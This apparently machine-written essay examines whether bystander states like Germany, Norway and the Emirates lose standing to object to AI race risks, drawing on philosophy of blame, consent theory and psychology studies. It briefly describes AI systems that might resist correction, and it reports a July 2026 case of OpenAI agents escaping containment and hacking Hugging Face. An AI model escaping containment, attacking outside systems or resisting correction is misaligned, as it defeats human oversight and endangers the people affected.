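# Do Bystander States Weaken Their Objection to AI Race Risks by Benefiting From AI or Wanting to Race?

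## The claim bystander states make, and three reasons given for discounting it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and they are doing so in a hurry. A bystander state does not develop frontier AI but would suffer if the race to develop it went wrong. Most states are bystanders by this definition, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Iceland, and a growing number of them have begun to complain about the dangers of developing AI so quickly.

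Most bystander states buy AI from the companies whose conduct worries them, many rely on the American military for their defence, and some spend public money on AI programmes meant to catch up with the leaders. A critic can say that a government in any of these positions is badly placed to complain about the risks of the AI race. Philosophers would call this a challenge to the government's standing, meaning its entitlement to press a complaint, as distinct from whether the complaint is true. Whether the challenge succeeds depends on exactly what bystander states claim, and on what rule would make their conduct weaken that claim.

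### How a race adds to the danger

Race risk is the added danger of catastrophe, through loss of control, war or large-scale misuse, that comes from developers or states hurrying to stay ahead of each other. It excludes any danger AI would pose even if nobody were racing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this might happen between the United States and China. In their account, the two states race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and then for superintelligence, which would far surpass humans. At most one side can win, so either may be overtaken. A race could also start a war, because it pushes armed forces to automate their decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leaves each side unsure how strong the other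 is and afraid that the balance of power is shifting. The racers could also lose control of the systems they build, which might pursue goals nobody wanted and resist correction.

Hurry can lead to loss of control because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A developer who spends six months checking that a system does what its makers intend gives a rival six months to overtake it, so two developers who would both prefer to be careful may each skip the checks for fear of falling behind. A race also draws money and people away from safety research, makes rivals less willing to do that research together, and encourages secrecy, which leaves outsiders with less information. Developers will disagree about what counts as safe in any case, and the least cautious of them may then decide for everyone, which the literature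 calls the unilateralist's curse.

The dangers of an AI race look different to bystander states such as Kenya and Iceland than to the United States. Being overtaken is mainly a problem for the states in the race, though a small ally of the loser might reasonably disagree. A war between nuclear powers, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, would also affect people who had no say in the race.

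Researchers dispute how large the risk is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that nobody can currently conceive of, and he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against one. Rendall and colleagues answer that being hard to picture doesn't make a threat improbable, and that the possible harm makes it foolish to ignore the threat even for people who think it is probably unfounded.

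It is also unclear whether the race has started. On their reading, China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and Washington's repeated loosening of export controls on advanced chips is odd for a government racing at full speed. They worry partly that talk of a race will start one.

We can ask about standing without settling any of this. But the question is only interesting if the risk is serious, because bystander states would have no complaint to lose if the danger were negligible. The rest of this report assumes that the risk is serious.

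### The Call of September 2026

The fullest joint statement of the bystanders' position is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. According to the accompanying press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed it. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so reports of "22 countries" are wrong. The countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, Spain, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South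 Africa.

The United States and China did not sign. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, and the Greek outlet Infocom adds Italy and Poland. The list of signatories stayed open and support grew. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October.

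The signatories begin by saying that AI can improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. They then warn that its rapid development poses serious risks if not properly managed, and mention AI systems that recently got round testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. The best-known case came two months earlier, in July, when hundreds of agents built by OpenAI escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports.

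They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. These are only requests, as the statement creates no agency, defines no thresholds and binds nobody (Hindustan Times, 2026).

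Two features of the text bear on whether the signatories are entitled to complain. They ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", so they want both protection from frontier AI and a fair share of it. They also do not ask anyone to slow down. Infocom reports that the organisers chose to talk about managing risks instead, and Stubb said that he and Støre do not take a doom-laden view of AI. He said he was worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems in lethal attacks.

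The Call is therefore milder than "stop racing". It does not contain the word "race", and the signatories accuse no country of anything. Reading it as a complaint about race risk requires an inference. The signatories repeat the warning of scientists and executives that development could outpace the ability to manage emerging risks, and if Rendall and colleagues are right that competition reduces caution, a race widens that gap. The inference seems fair, but a government that signed could deny having made it.

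### Four different claims

"Bystander states object to the race" can mean at least four things, and a reply that works against one may fail against another.

The most basic claim is a right not to be endangered. People in Kenya can demand that nobody expose them to a grave danger without adequate justification. This right cannot rule out all risk, since every aircraft that crosses a country imposes a little on the people below, and philosophers disagree about which risks it does rule out. The right belongs first to the people at risk, and their government asserts it on their behalf, which matters whenever someone argues that the government's conduct has cancelled it. The demand for mandatory testing before deployment comes closest to this claim.

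Bystander states also claim a say in the decision, separately from their claim to safety. A country could have its say, lose the argument and remain in danger, or it could turn out safe and still object to how others decided its fate. States do have places to talk. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance, for which the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July. But The Jakarta Post reported that American and Chinese economic officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns between their two countries on the day before the Call came out. The proposed institution would address this claim through its power to convene states at capability thresholds.

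A bystander may also claim protection before anything happens, such as incident reports, expertise in testing models, or defensive tools. It may also claim compensation for harm done, or perhaps for exposure to the risk itself. The signatories ask for a good deal of protection but do not mention compensation.

The last claim is an entitlement to blame the racers, that is, to condemn them, demand that they justify themselves, and expect an apology. Unlike the other claims, which concern what the racers owe, this one concerns who may reproach them for not providing it. It is also the claim that the Call's signatories exercise least.

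An example shows why these should be kept separate. Suppose a man stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats. His neighbours might want him to remove the fireworks, let them vote on whether the fireworks stay, install sprinklers at his own expense, or apologise. If he installs the sprinklers, he still hasn't asked anyone's permission. Now suppose one of the neighbours smokes in bed. Perhaps she is the wrong person to lecture him about recklessness, but it would take a further argument to show that her smoking permits him to endanger her life.

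### Three objections

Three of the signatories illustrate the conduct that critics can point to.

Germany is a customer for American AI. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched off access to two of them for all users. Days later the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes European leaders using the meeting to ask for access to the newest American models. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that all countries should have access to the potential of these technologies, and von der Leyen argued that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models. Three months later both of them signed the Call. The scheme under discussion at the G7 would have let "trusted partners" use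 the models to strengthen their cyber defences, and Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* notes that security experts feared the same models could make attacks much more powerful. Europe therefore wanted to buy American AI partly to protect itself from the kind of danger it would soon complain about.

Norway, which helped launch the Call, has no nuclear weapons of its own but belongs to NATO, whose members promise to defend one another. It is under a security umbrella, meaning that a stronger state, in this case the United States, has promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Ten of the other countries on the launch list are also NATO members.

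The United Arab Emirates is an aspirant state, meaning one that says it wants its own frontier AI but does not have it. Its national strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, has released the Falcon family of language models since 2023. Falcon trails the leading American and Chinese models.

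Each kind of conduct supplies the premise of an objection, and each objection needs a rule to get from the premise to its conclusion.

| Objection | Premise | Rule | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From benefit (Germany) | Its people and firms use AI that the race helped to produce, and its government asks for more. | Whoever willingly takes the benefits of an activity accepts the risks that come with it. | It has given up its complaint about the risks. |
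| From shelter (Norway) | Its defence rests on American strength, and leadership in AI helps to keep America strong. | Whoever relies on another's strength may not object to what the other does to keep it. | It may not object to the American side of the race. |
| From aspiration (the Emirates) | It builds models and would race at the frontier if it could. | Nobody may condemn in others what they do, or would do, themselves. | It may not condemn the states that are racing. |

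The wording is a reconstruction that applies to AI a kind of reply familiar from nuclear and climate politics. Non-nuclear allies of the United States that call for disarmament are told that American warheads protect them. Norwegian ministers have been criticized for years because their country urges others to cut emissions while selling oil and gas.

Some of these premises are more certain than others. Germany's purchases and Norway's alliance are matters of record, but the objection from shelter also requires that American protection depend on American speed in AI, which is much less certain. Any claim about what the Emirates would do with enough chips and engineers to reach the frontier is a guess, though a reasonable one.

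Most of the disagreement is about the rules. The rule in the first row treats buying as waiver, which means giving up a claim by agreeing, in words or by conduct, to what would otherwise be a wrong. The same purchases can also support a charge of complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. On that charge, the problem is that Germany's money, like that of investors and suppliers, helps to fund the race. Either waiver or complicity could apply to a state without the other. Buying also gives states a way to press their complaint, because they can threaten to stop. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that middle powers should make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits.

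The three objections also differ in how much they rule out. The objection from benefit, if it works, removes a claim altogether. The objection from shelter leaves Norway free to object to China. The objection from aspiration is a charge of hypocrisy, that the critic does, or would do, what it criticises. On its own, it affects only the entitlement to condemn. Moving from "you may not condemn us" to "you have no right to be safe from us" requires another premise, so each objection has to be tested against all four claims separately.

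One government often faces several of these objections at once. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) commits the two NATO members to exploring work together on frontier models, with safety as a founding principle, half a year before both signed the Call. Every row of the table applies to Germany. At the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, according to Curs de Guvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, Merz and the Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten, another signatory, joined a pledge to put Europe back in the AI race and narrow the gap with the United States and China. A state such as Kenya has no American nuclear guarantee and no frontier programme, but its people use American AI as people elsewhere do, so if buying it were enough to lose the right to object, almost no government could still object.

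## What it means to lose standing to object

A person accused of doing wrong can reply by pointing to the accuser's own conduct. In an example from G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006), Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed an evening at the club, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro stayed away twice last week. Cohen was one of the first philosophers to ask who has standing to condemn others.

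In a radio interview in May 2003, Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador in London, told the BBC that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians, whatever grievances the Palestinians had. Cohen did not dispute this, but the interview angered him because he doubted that a spokesman for Israel was entitled to say it with such indignation.

### Stating a wrong and condemning it

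Cohen's explanation depends on the difference between saying that an act is wrong and condemning it. If Shtauber had remarked in passing that he found the Palestinian attacks morally awful, Cohen would not have complained. Someone who condemns an act also takes the position of a judge and invites others to join him. People seem to recognise the difference in ordinary speech. They say "What she did was wrong, but I'm in no position to criticise her", and nobody replies that anyone may criticise anyone, whatever their own record.

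Cohen lists three ways to resist a condemnation. The accused can deny having done the thing, admit it but offer a justification or excuse, or challenge the critic's standing to condemn. Standing can be challenged in two ways. "Look who's talking" means that the critic has done something similar or worse, and it fails if the critic can point to a relevant difference, such as having been ill. "You're involved in it yourself" means that the critic shares responsibility for the act he condemns, because he ordered it, asked for it or supplied the means. This second challenge doesn't require the critic to have done anything similar himself. Cohen's example is a bank robber who asks his accuser why he handed over the combination to the safe.

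A critic could say "Look who's talking" to the United Arab Emirates, which wants frontier AI of its own. "You're involved in it yourself" fits Germany as a paying customer, and perhaps Norway, if its reliance on American power helps to keep the race going. Someone who says that Germany accepted the risks by accepting the benefits is arguing that Germany agreed and that nobody has wronged it. On Cohen's list, that is a justification, not a challenge to Germany's standing. It is a stronger claim than a charge of hypocrisy and needs much more support.

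Neither challenge to standing affects third parties. Cohen thinks the officer who gave a Nazi order cannot condemn the clerk who obeyed it, but anyone else can. He also doesn't think that people without standing should always keep quiet, and he favours a condemnation from such a person if it would save children. He suggests that wicked superpowers may do better to denounce each other's crimes than to stay silent, since the rest of the world then hears about both. He also allows that taking part in a wrong might give someone a duty to condemn it while removing the right to do so. If so, Germany's duty to speak up might grow stronger the more its money helps to fund the race, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to be quiet.

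### Why hypocrisy would cost a critic anything

Goldstein's reply feels fair, but it is hard to say why. R. Jay Wallace offered an explanation in 2010, which Patrick Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) quotes at length and then rejects. On Wallace's view, anyone who blames another person commits himself to examining his own conduct in the same way. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral disapproval. The hypocrite disregards that interest in the person he blames but protects it in himself, so he treats other people as mattering less than he does. On this view, a critic who has done the same thing can still blame others if he has examined his own conduct and faced up to it.

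Todd thinks Wallace cannot give this commitment the right strength. Suppose a friend promises to collect you from the airport and forgets. If blame always created a strict duty of self-examination, it would be wrong to get annoyed before reviewing your own record of collecting people, which seems absurd when that record is good. If blame only strengthened a general duty to examine oneself from time to time, a hypocrite might blame someone today and examine himself on some other occasion without violating that duty.

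Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) begins with two law school applicants, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. Fritz and Miller argue that the fault lies in Jeff being disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, with no good reason for the difference.

1. Someone with this uneven disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the idea that moral rules apply to everyone impartially.
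2. He thereby rejects the equality of persons, from which that impartiality follows.
3. The equality of persons is what gives anyone the right to blame others.
4. Whoever rejects the ground of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable. A son who disowns his parents cannot come back years later and claim an inheritance as their son.
5. So Jeff forfeits the right to blame people for cheating.

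Since the condition concerns dispositions, a bad record alone does not remove someone's standing. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who often lies out of weakness and feels awful every time, but may still blame other liars. A perfect record does not guarantee standing either. Someone who never lies but excuses one favourite friend for lying loses the standing to blame other liars. By this rule, a government that condemned American haste in AI but excused Chinese haste would lose its standing to object to either, even if it had no AI programme.

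Todd finds that result implausible. He imagines terrorists who have attacked Paris telling Westerners that they may not condemn the attack because they hardly noticed a similar one in Turkey ten months earlier. Todd says the charge of uneven concern may be fair, but it would be bizarre if it took away anyone's right to condemn the attack. Someone who blames unevenly still has the right to blame but uses it unfairly. On this view, the government that excuses China should condemn China as well, but its complaint against the United States stands.

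Todd's own condition is commitment. A critic has standing if he endorses the value that the wrongdoer violated and has at least some motivation to act on it. Todd therefore treats Cohen's two replies as one. A critic's past conduct and his involvement in the act are both evidence that he doesn't really care, and neither disqualifies him if the evidence is misleading. He illustrates this with Jonas, a Nazi camp commander who secretly opposes the regime. To keep up appearances, Jonas orders a guard to watch the fence, having picked the man he thinks most likely to let escaping prisoners go. The guard sounds the alarm and the prisoners die. Jonas gave the order, and yet it seems that he can condemn the guard for obeying it. (Todd also denies standing to people who would do the wrong if only they could, which matters for aspirant states.)

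Todd's test is probably the easiest to apply to governments, because it doesn't depend on whether a government feels guilty. Under it, buying American models proves little, since a government can want careful development and also need to defend its networks. The agreement between Canada and Norway to explore building frontier models with safety as a founding principle is some evidence of commitment, though weak. A government that demanded independent testing of American models but exempted its own laboratories without a good reason would likely lose standing to object under the accounts of Wallace, Fritz and Miller, and Todd.

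Some philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose standing to blame. Macalester Bell agrees that hypocrisy is a fault, but she argues that people also blame each other in mean, petty and arrogant ways, and nobody thinks pettiness cancels the right to blame. She adds that blame can teach and motivate even when it comes from the morally corrupt. She also worries that if past wrongdoing removed standing, hardly anyone could blame anyone for lying. Fritz and Miller reply that blame can be useful even when the blamer has no right to it, that petty people don't deny the equality of persons as hypocrites do, and that past liars who would now blame themselves keep their standing.

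Daniela Dover's *The Walk and the Talk* (2019) is sceptical for another reason. She traces the ban on hypocritical criticism to the habit of seeing criticism as either a punishment or a lesson. If criticism is often part of a conversation about what to do, a speaker's faults seem a poor reason to stop listening.

Philosophers have not settled on any of these positions. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality explanation against three objections. Todd admits that he cannot say why commitment is necessary and suggests that it may be a basic moral fact. *Casting the first stone* (2023), a reply to Cohen's paper of the same main title, applies the commitment test to Cohen himself. It concludes that anger moved him to condemn Israel and that he therefore had no standing to do it. If philosophers can disagree about the motives behind one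 carefully argued article, a cabinet's motives will be much harder to establish.

### What a successful objection takes away

If the sceptics are wrong and a bystander government is plainly a hypocrite about AI, it loses its entitlement to blame the racers. This means it may not condemn them, and they can refuse to explain themselves to it.

If the race was wrong, it is still wrong when an objector loses standing, because "Who are you to blame me?" is not an argument about the act. As Todd notes, though, people who say it often mean something more. A teenager who reminds her parents that they went to parties with alcohol is usually arguing that such parties aren't so bad. Similarly, a critic might infer from the Emirates' ambitions that even worried governments don't find the race very frightening. That is a legitimate argument about the size of the risk, but it seems weak, since a government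 may want to race mainly because others already are.

Other people also keep their standing to object. Cohen adds a member called Hockenstein, who attends the club faithfully and is entitled to condemn both Goldstein and Shapiro. If Germany's purchases disqualified it from objecting, a state or a group of citizens that had made no such purchases could still make the same complaint.

The right not to be endangered is the most important of the four claims, and Jeff can keep it even if he forfeits the right to blame. Fritz and Miller hold that people have both the right to blame and the right not to suffer unjust harm because they are equal, so rejecting equality might seem to forfeit both. But inalienable rights cannot be forfeited, and the right not to suffer unjust harm is a good candidate for one. Jeff also rejects only his equality with others as a target of blame for cheating, not everyone's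 equal claim to safety. Without some limit of this kind, a burglar who was indignant about burglary would lose his right not to be robbed.

Racers can decline to justify themselves to a hypocrite, but they would still owe a justification to the people they put at risk, whoever asks for it. The signatories of the Call condemned nobody, so a charge of hypocrisy could at most take away their right to condemn, which they had not used.

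Todd describes a shopkeeper, Simon, who shoplifts from other shops and is enraged when somebody shoplifts from his. Todd denies that Simon is entitled to his outrage, even though he is the victim. But Simon can still demand the goods back, call the police and buy a better lock. A passer-by who shoplifts and lectures the thief has no claim of his own, because the goods were never his. On this account, the victim and the outsider lose the same entitlement to outrage, but the victim still has his own claim. Bystander states are in Simon's position, since a war or an uncontrolled AI system could kill their own people.

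### Governments and the people they speak for

Simon is one person, but Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, speaks for more than 80 million people. Few of them had any part in deciding what their government would buy or build, and millions of them are children.

Governments also change, and the philosophers can allow for this fairly easily because they tie standing to the critic's present attitudes. Cohen leaves room for a reformed Nazi officer to condemn an unreformed subordinate. Todd discusses Paul, who abandons his wife and baby at 25, later becomes a devoted father, and at 45 is indignant with a young man who abandons his own family. Todd thinks Paul may blame the young man, provided Paul doesn't pretend to find such behaviour incomprehensible. He adds that a reputation as a reliable judge takes longer to recover than standing does.

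A new government that reversed its predecessor's AI policy could make the same case for itself, though other governments might wait to see whether the change lasted. Hypocrisy doesn't pass from one government to the next as debts do, because a debt comes from a promise made in the state's name, while hypocrisy is a fault in somebody's current attitudes. But a leader who holds both positions himself can't use this defence. Merz's plea for access to American models and his signature on the Call came only three months apart, so a change of government can't explain any tension between them.

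Children raise a deeper problem for the objection. Palestinian bombers might say that they target only Israelis complicit in their oppression. Cohen answers that no defensible theory of complicity, however broad, could cover everyone in a Tel Aviv café, because some customers are children and some aren't Israeli citizens. Similarly, a German six-year-old isn't answerable for her government's software contracts. She has a right not to be endangered, and she has done nothing that could weaken it. When Merz asserts that right for her, he acts much as a guardian or a lawyer would. A father who smokes in bed can still insist, for his daughter's sake, that a neighbour remove fireworks from the cellar, and his smoking doesn't entitle the neighbour to refuse.

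A government can lose standing even though it always speaks for somebody innocent. Shtauber spoke for Israeli children as well, and if that had been enough, Cohen would have had no case against him. Every state has children, so Washington and Beijing could condemn each other's haste on behalf of their own children without either of them slowing down. The children's innocence preserves what people owe them, including safety and perhaps compensation, but whether Merz is entitled to be indignant depends on his own commitments.

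Adult citizens fall in between. Todd imagines a second speech, in which terrorists call Western taxpayers terrorists too, because their taxes pay for bombs that kill civilians. He thinks the taxpayers have to deny this, because they would lose their standing to blame if they admitted it. If so, a citizen's standing depends on what that citizen did. A minister who signed the contracts bears more responsibility than someone who voted for the minister's party, who bears more than someone who voted against it. An accusation that "Germany" is hypocritical probably applies to a few hundred people.

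### How audiences react to hypocrites

An accusation of hypocrisy can reduce support for a government, whether or not it weakens the government's standing to object. Researchers tested this in August and September 2021 with 2,452 American adults. Each participant read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreated refugees, and in the other, it secretly funded a candidate in a French election. In both, the United States criticised the government and threatened to punish it. The researchers randomly varied whether the culprit was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and how it responded. It made no comment, denied the charge, or engaged in "whataboutism" by accusing the United States of similar conduct recently, similar conduct decades ago, or something unrelated (torturing terrorism suspects).

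Pointing to similar American misdeeds lowered approval of the American criticism by 18 percentage points compared with making no comment, and lowered support for sanctions by 10. When the similar misdeeds were decades old, the drops were 13 and 9 points. Pointing to unrelated misdeeds lowered approval by 7 points and did not significantly change support for sanctions. Approval fell by about the same amount whether the accusation came from an adversary (21 points for Russia) or a friend (22 for Germany). By the researchers' estimate, about 32% of the drop in approval came from people no longer believing that the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. Another 12% came from doubts that the United States was the right country to police others, and only 5% from the belief that the two countries were morally equivalent.

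A second experiment, with 3,200 American adults in January 2022, included replies from the United States. None of these replies helped in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and citing America's wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8.

These are judgments by Americans about their own government, a superpower, so they are only a rough guide to how Norwegians would react if Washington accused Oslo of hypocrisy. But support for sanctions fell along with support for the criticism, which is troubling for bystander states. Even on the strictest philosophical account, hypocrisy removes only the entitlement to blame, and a further argument is needed to show that a hypocrite may not act against the wrong. Audiences don't seem to make this distinction. A middle power that threatened to close its market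 to untested models could therefore lose public support when accused of hypocrisy, even if the accusation had no bearing on whether the threat was justified.

Ghezae, Yang and Yu (2025), in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, asked more directly who seems entitled to blame, in five studies with 1,316 Americans in total. In one study, 211 participants each read one of two stories. In the first, Mark sometimes hits his dog out of frustration, and James blames him for it. In the second, a critic objects to somebody cheating on a romantic partner. Depending on the version, the critic had done the same thing himself, had behaved well in the same position, or had never been in it (in one version, James has no dog). Participants rated the critic's standing to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. Across both stories, critics who had done the same thing scored about 49 points lower than critics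 who had behaved well, and 44 points lower than critics without the experience. The scores of the latter two groups did not differ significantly. People seem to assume that a critic has standing until he shows otherwise, which would favour a state like Kenya that has no frontier programme.

Participants thought the wrongdoer about equally blameworthy whatever the critic's record, with average ratings between 84 and 90 out of 100. Like Cohen, they separated the critic's standing from the wrong. But they said that if they were the wrongdoer, they would be less inclined to accept blame from a critic who had done the same thing than from one who had behaved well, a difference of 28 points.

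In another study, Ghezae and colleagues told 213 participants about people who failed in their jobs, such as a chef who ignored a customer's request for little salt. Participants gave critics in the same job who had made the same careless mistake about 30 points less standing to blame than careful critics. Critics in a different job who had broken a different rule, such as a headwaiter who was always rude to customers, lost about 18 points. This is some evidence against Fritz and Miller's view that lost standing is tied to the particular norm at issue. Todd might explain the result by saying that the headwaiter and the chef both failed to care about customers. The result also suggests that a government's bad record on one subject could weaken its complaint about another.

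Experiments like these can't establish that anyone has lost a right. If most people shrugged when a burglar reported being burgled, the burglar would find it hard to get help, but the police would still have a duty to investigate. The results bear indirectly on the philosophy, because Todd and others argue partly from ordinary moral practice, and experiments can help test whether they describe it correctly. Ghezae and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people saw those who suffer from a policy as more entitled to protest against it. That perception may help bystander states persuade an audience, whether or not victims really have more standing to blame.

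Governments that benefit from AI or want to race might reasonably ask whether to admit it when they object. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, ran four studies on what people dislike about hypocrites, including an online study with 619 participants (Association for Psychological Science, *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*). They found that people take condemnation as a sign that the speaker behaves well, and find it more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied about their own morality, but they judged critics much less harshly if the critics admitted to doing what they condemned. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jordan as saying that people saw these "honest hypocrites" as no worse than wrongdoers who had kept quiet.

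If deception is what people resent, the signatories of the Call are in a fairly good position, because they asked openly for a share of AI's benefits and nobody could think they were pretending to abstain. But confession has had mixed results elsewhere. In the fifth study by Ghezae and colleagues, critics who acknowledged their past wrongdoing and felt guilty about it regained only a modest amount of standing. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues studied people who openly take a nuanced moral position, and concluded in a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that this is received even worse than hypocrisy. The signatories' position is nuanced in this way, since they say the race is dangerous but would like to build some AI themselves.

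Schaefer and Jeffers use game theory to model the norm against hypocrisy as a way to keep moral talk reliable by discouraging people from sending false signals about themselves. In University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025), one of them says that knowing this function helps people judge when someone is misusing a charge of hypocrisy for political purposes. Germany's purchases of American AI are public, and its chancellor asked for more of it in front of the world's press. An American official who brought up those purchases in reply to the Call would not be exposing a false signal, because Germany had not sent one.

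## Whether accepting a benefit gives up the claim

Instead of accusing Germany of hypocrisy, an American official could argue that it agreed to the risk. The German government knows that American companies rush to build their models and that rushing adds to the danger, but it still asked for the newest ones. People who knowingly seek something normally accept what comes with it, which is why a boxer can't complain that his opponent punched him.

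If that reply works, Germany loses its right not to be put at risk, and with it any claim to compensation, as well as the right to blame. In the same way, a boxer who steps into the ring gives up his right not to be punched, so he can't claim damages for an ordinary black eye.

A boxer accepts the risk of being punched by entering the ring, and can avoid it by staying out. A German hospital that buys an American model to help read scans likewise accepts some avoidable risks, such as a missed tumour. But the risks of the AI race reach the hospital's patients whether or not it buys anything. The purchase therefore shows that the hospital thinks the model is worth the price, not that anyone in Germany thinks the race is worth the risk.

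The official can still insist that using the product counts as agreement, whatever the user thinks of the race. Political philosophers have argued about such claims since the seventeenth century.

### Agreeing without saying so

John Locke argued that people who never promised to obey a government should still obey it, because they consent tacitly by enjoying any part of its territory. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, lists what Locke counted as consent: owning land, lodging in a house, travelling on a highway, and even just being in the country. By the same reasoning, anyone whose bank or hospital runs on American AI would be consenting to how the developers make it, including a German six-year-old whose X-ray was processed by an American model.

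David Hume replied to this kind of argument in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He imagined a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and stays only because he would drown if he jumped. Hume thought it absurd to say that this man had freely accepted the captain's authority. Some bystander states are in a similar position. A health minister may discover that half the country's hospitals already depend on foreign models that no minister chose, and that removing them would hurt patients. Whether governments could have refused is a separate question. Hume's example does little to help Merz's case, because he knowingly asked at the G7 to be included.

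Simmons's account of consent helps him more. To consent, Simmons says, is to give someone a right to do what they would otherwise have no right to do, and people can only do this intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily. They can do it by keeping quiet. His example is a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. Silence counts as agreement here because the situation meets five conditions:

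1. Everyone can tell that their consent is at issue.
2. There is a period for objecting, and everyone knows how to object.
3. Everyone knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy. (It would not be if members had to do a back handspring to register dissent.)
5. Objecting doesn't bring terrible consequences, such as dismissal and prison.

A hospital's software contract fails the first condition on this list. It settles things like price and data protection, and neither side treats signing it as a vote on how fast the supplier should build its next model. Nobody opens a period for objections to the race or announces when it has closed. Germany also objected, mildly, by signing the Call. Simmons describes a similar case, in which a man named Jones takes water from a neighbourhood well he had opposed, shouting that this doesn't mean he is joining the scheme. Simmons thinks it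 would be ludicrous to say that Jones consents by taking the water.

If a government signed a treaty expressly accepting the risks of the race in return for early access to models, its objection would be much harder to defend than Germany's is now. Simmons thinks people can bind themselves even to unjust institutions, although he also holds that a promise to help with a murder binds nobody. Even with such a treaty, it would be unclear how a cabinet can give away the safety of people who never agreed to it, including young children.

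Hanna Pitkin, as Simmons reports, asked why Locke stressed consent at all if nearly everything people do counts as consent. She concluded that what mattered to Locke was whether the government behaved properly. Simmons thinks she misread Locke, who may have meant that consent is necessary but not sufficient. Her puzzle still applies to AI. If every user of American software has agreed to the race, we learn nothing about users from their agreement, and the official again has to defend the race itself.

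### Fair shares

Taking a benefit might bind people without their agreement. In 1955, H. L. A. Hart proposed what is now known as the principle of fair play. He argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit.

Robert Nozick thought that if receiving a benefit created a duty to repay it, people could impose debts on their neighbours. The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes his example, in which the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood find a public address system. They assign everyone, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You listen for 138 days and then your day comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to take your turn, even if you had enjoyed the broadcasts.

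Simmons agrees about the listener but keeps the principle, because he thinks it applies only to people who accept a benefit, not to those who merely receive it. Accepting a benefit means trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly. The listener merely received the broadcasts, since he could avoid them only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Jones, who walks to the well at night and carries water home, has accepted a benefit, so he owes his neighbours a share of the cost even though he never consented to the scheme.

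A country accepts some of AI's benefits and simply receives others. A hospital that signs up and pays for a model has accepted it. But a country also receives cheaper medicines that foreign chemists found with AI's help, and could avoid them only by cutting itself off from trade. Simmons calls benefits like these "open", and he thinks people rarely accept them in the sense that creates an obligation. He notes that Canadians benefit when Americans obey American laws, and nobody thinks this binds Canadians to the American political system.

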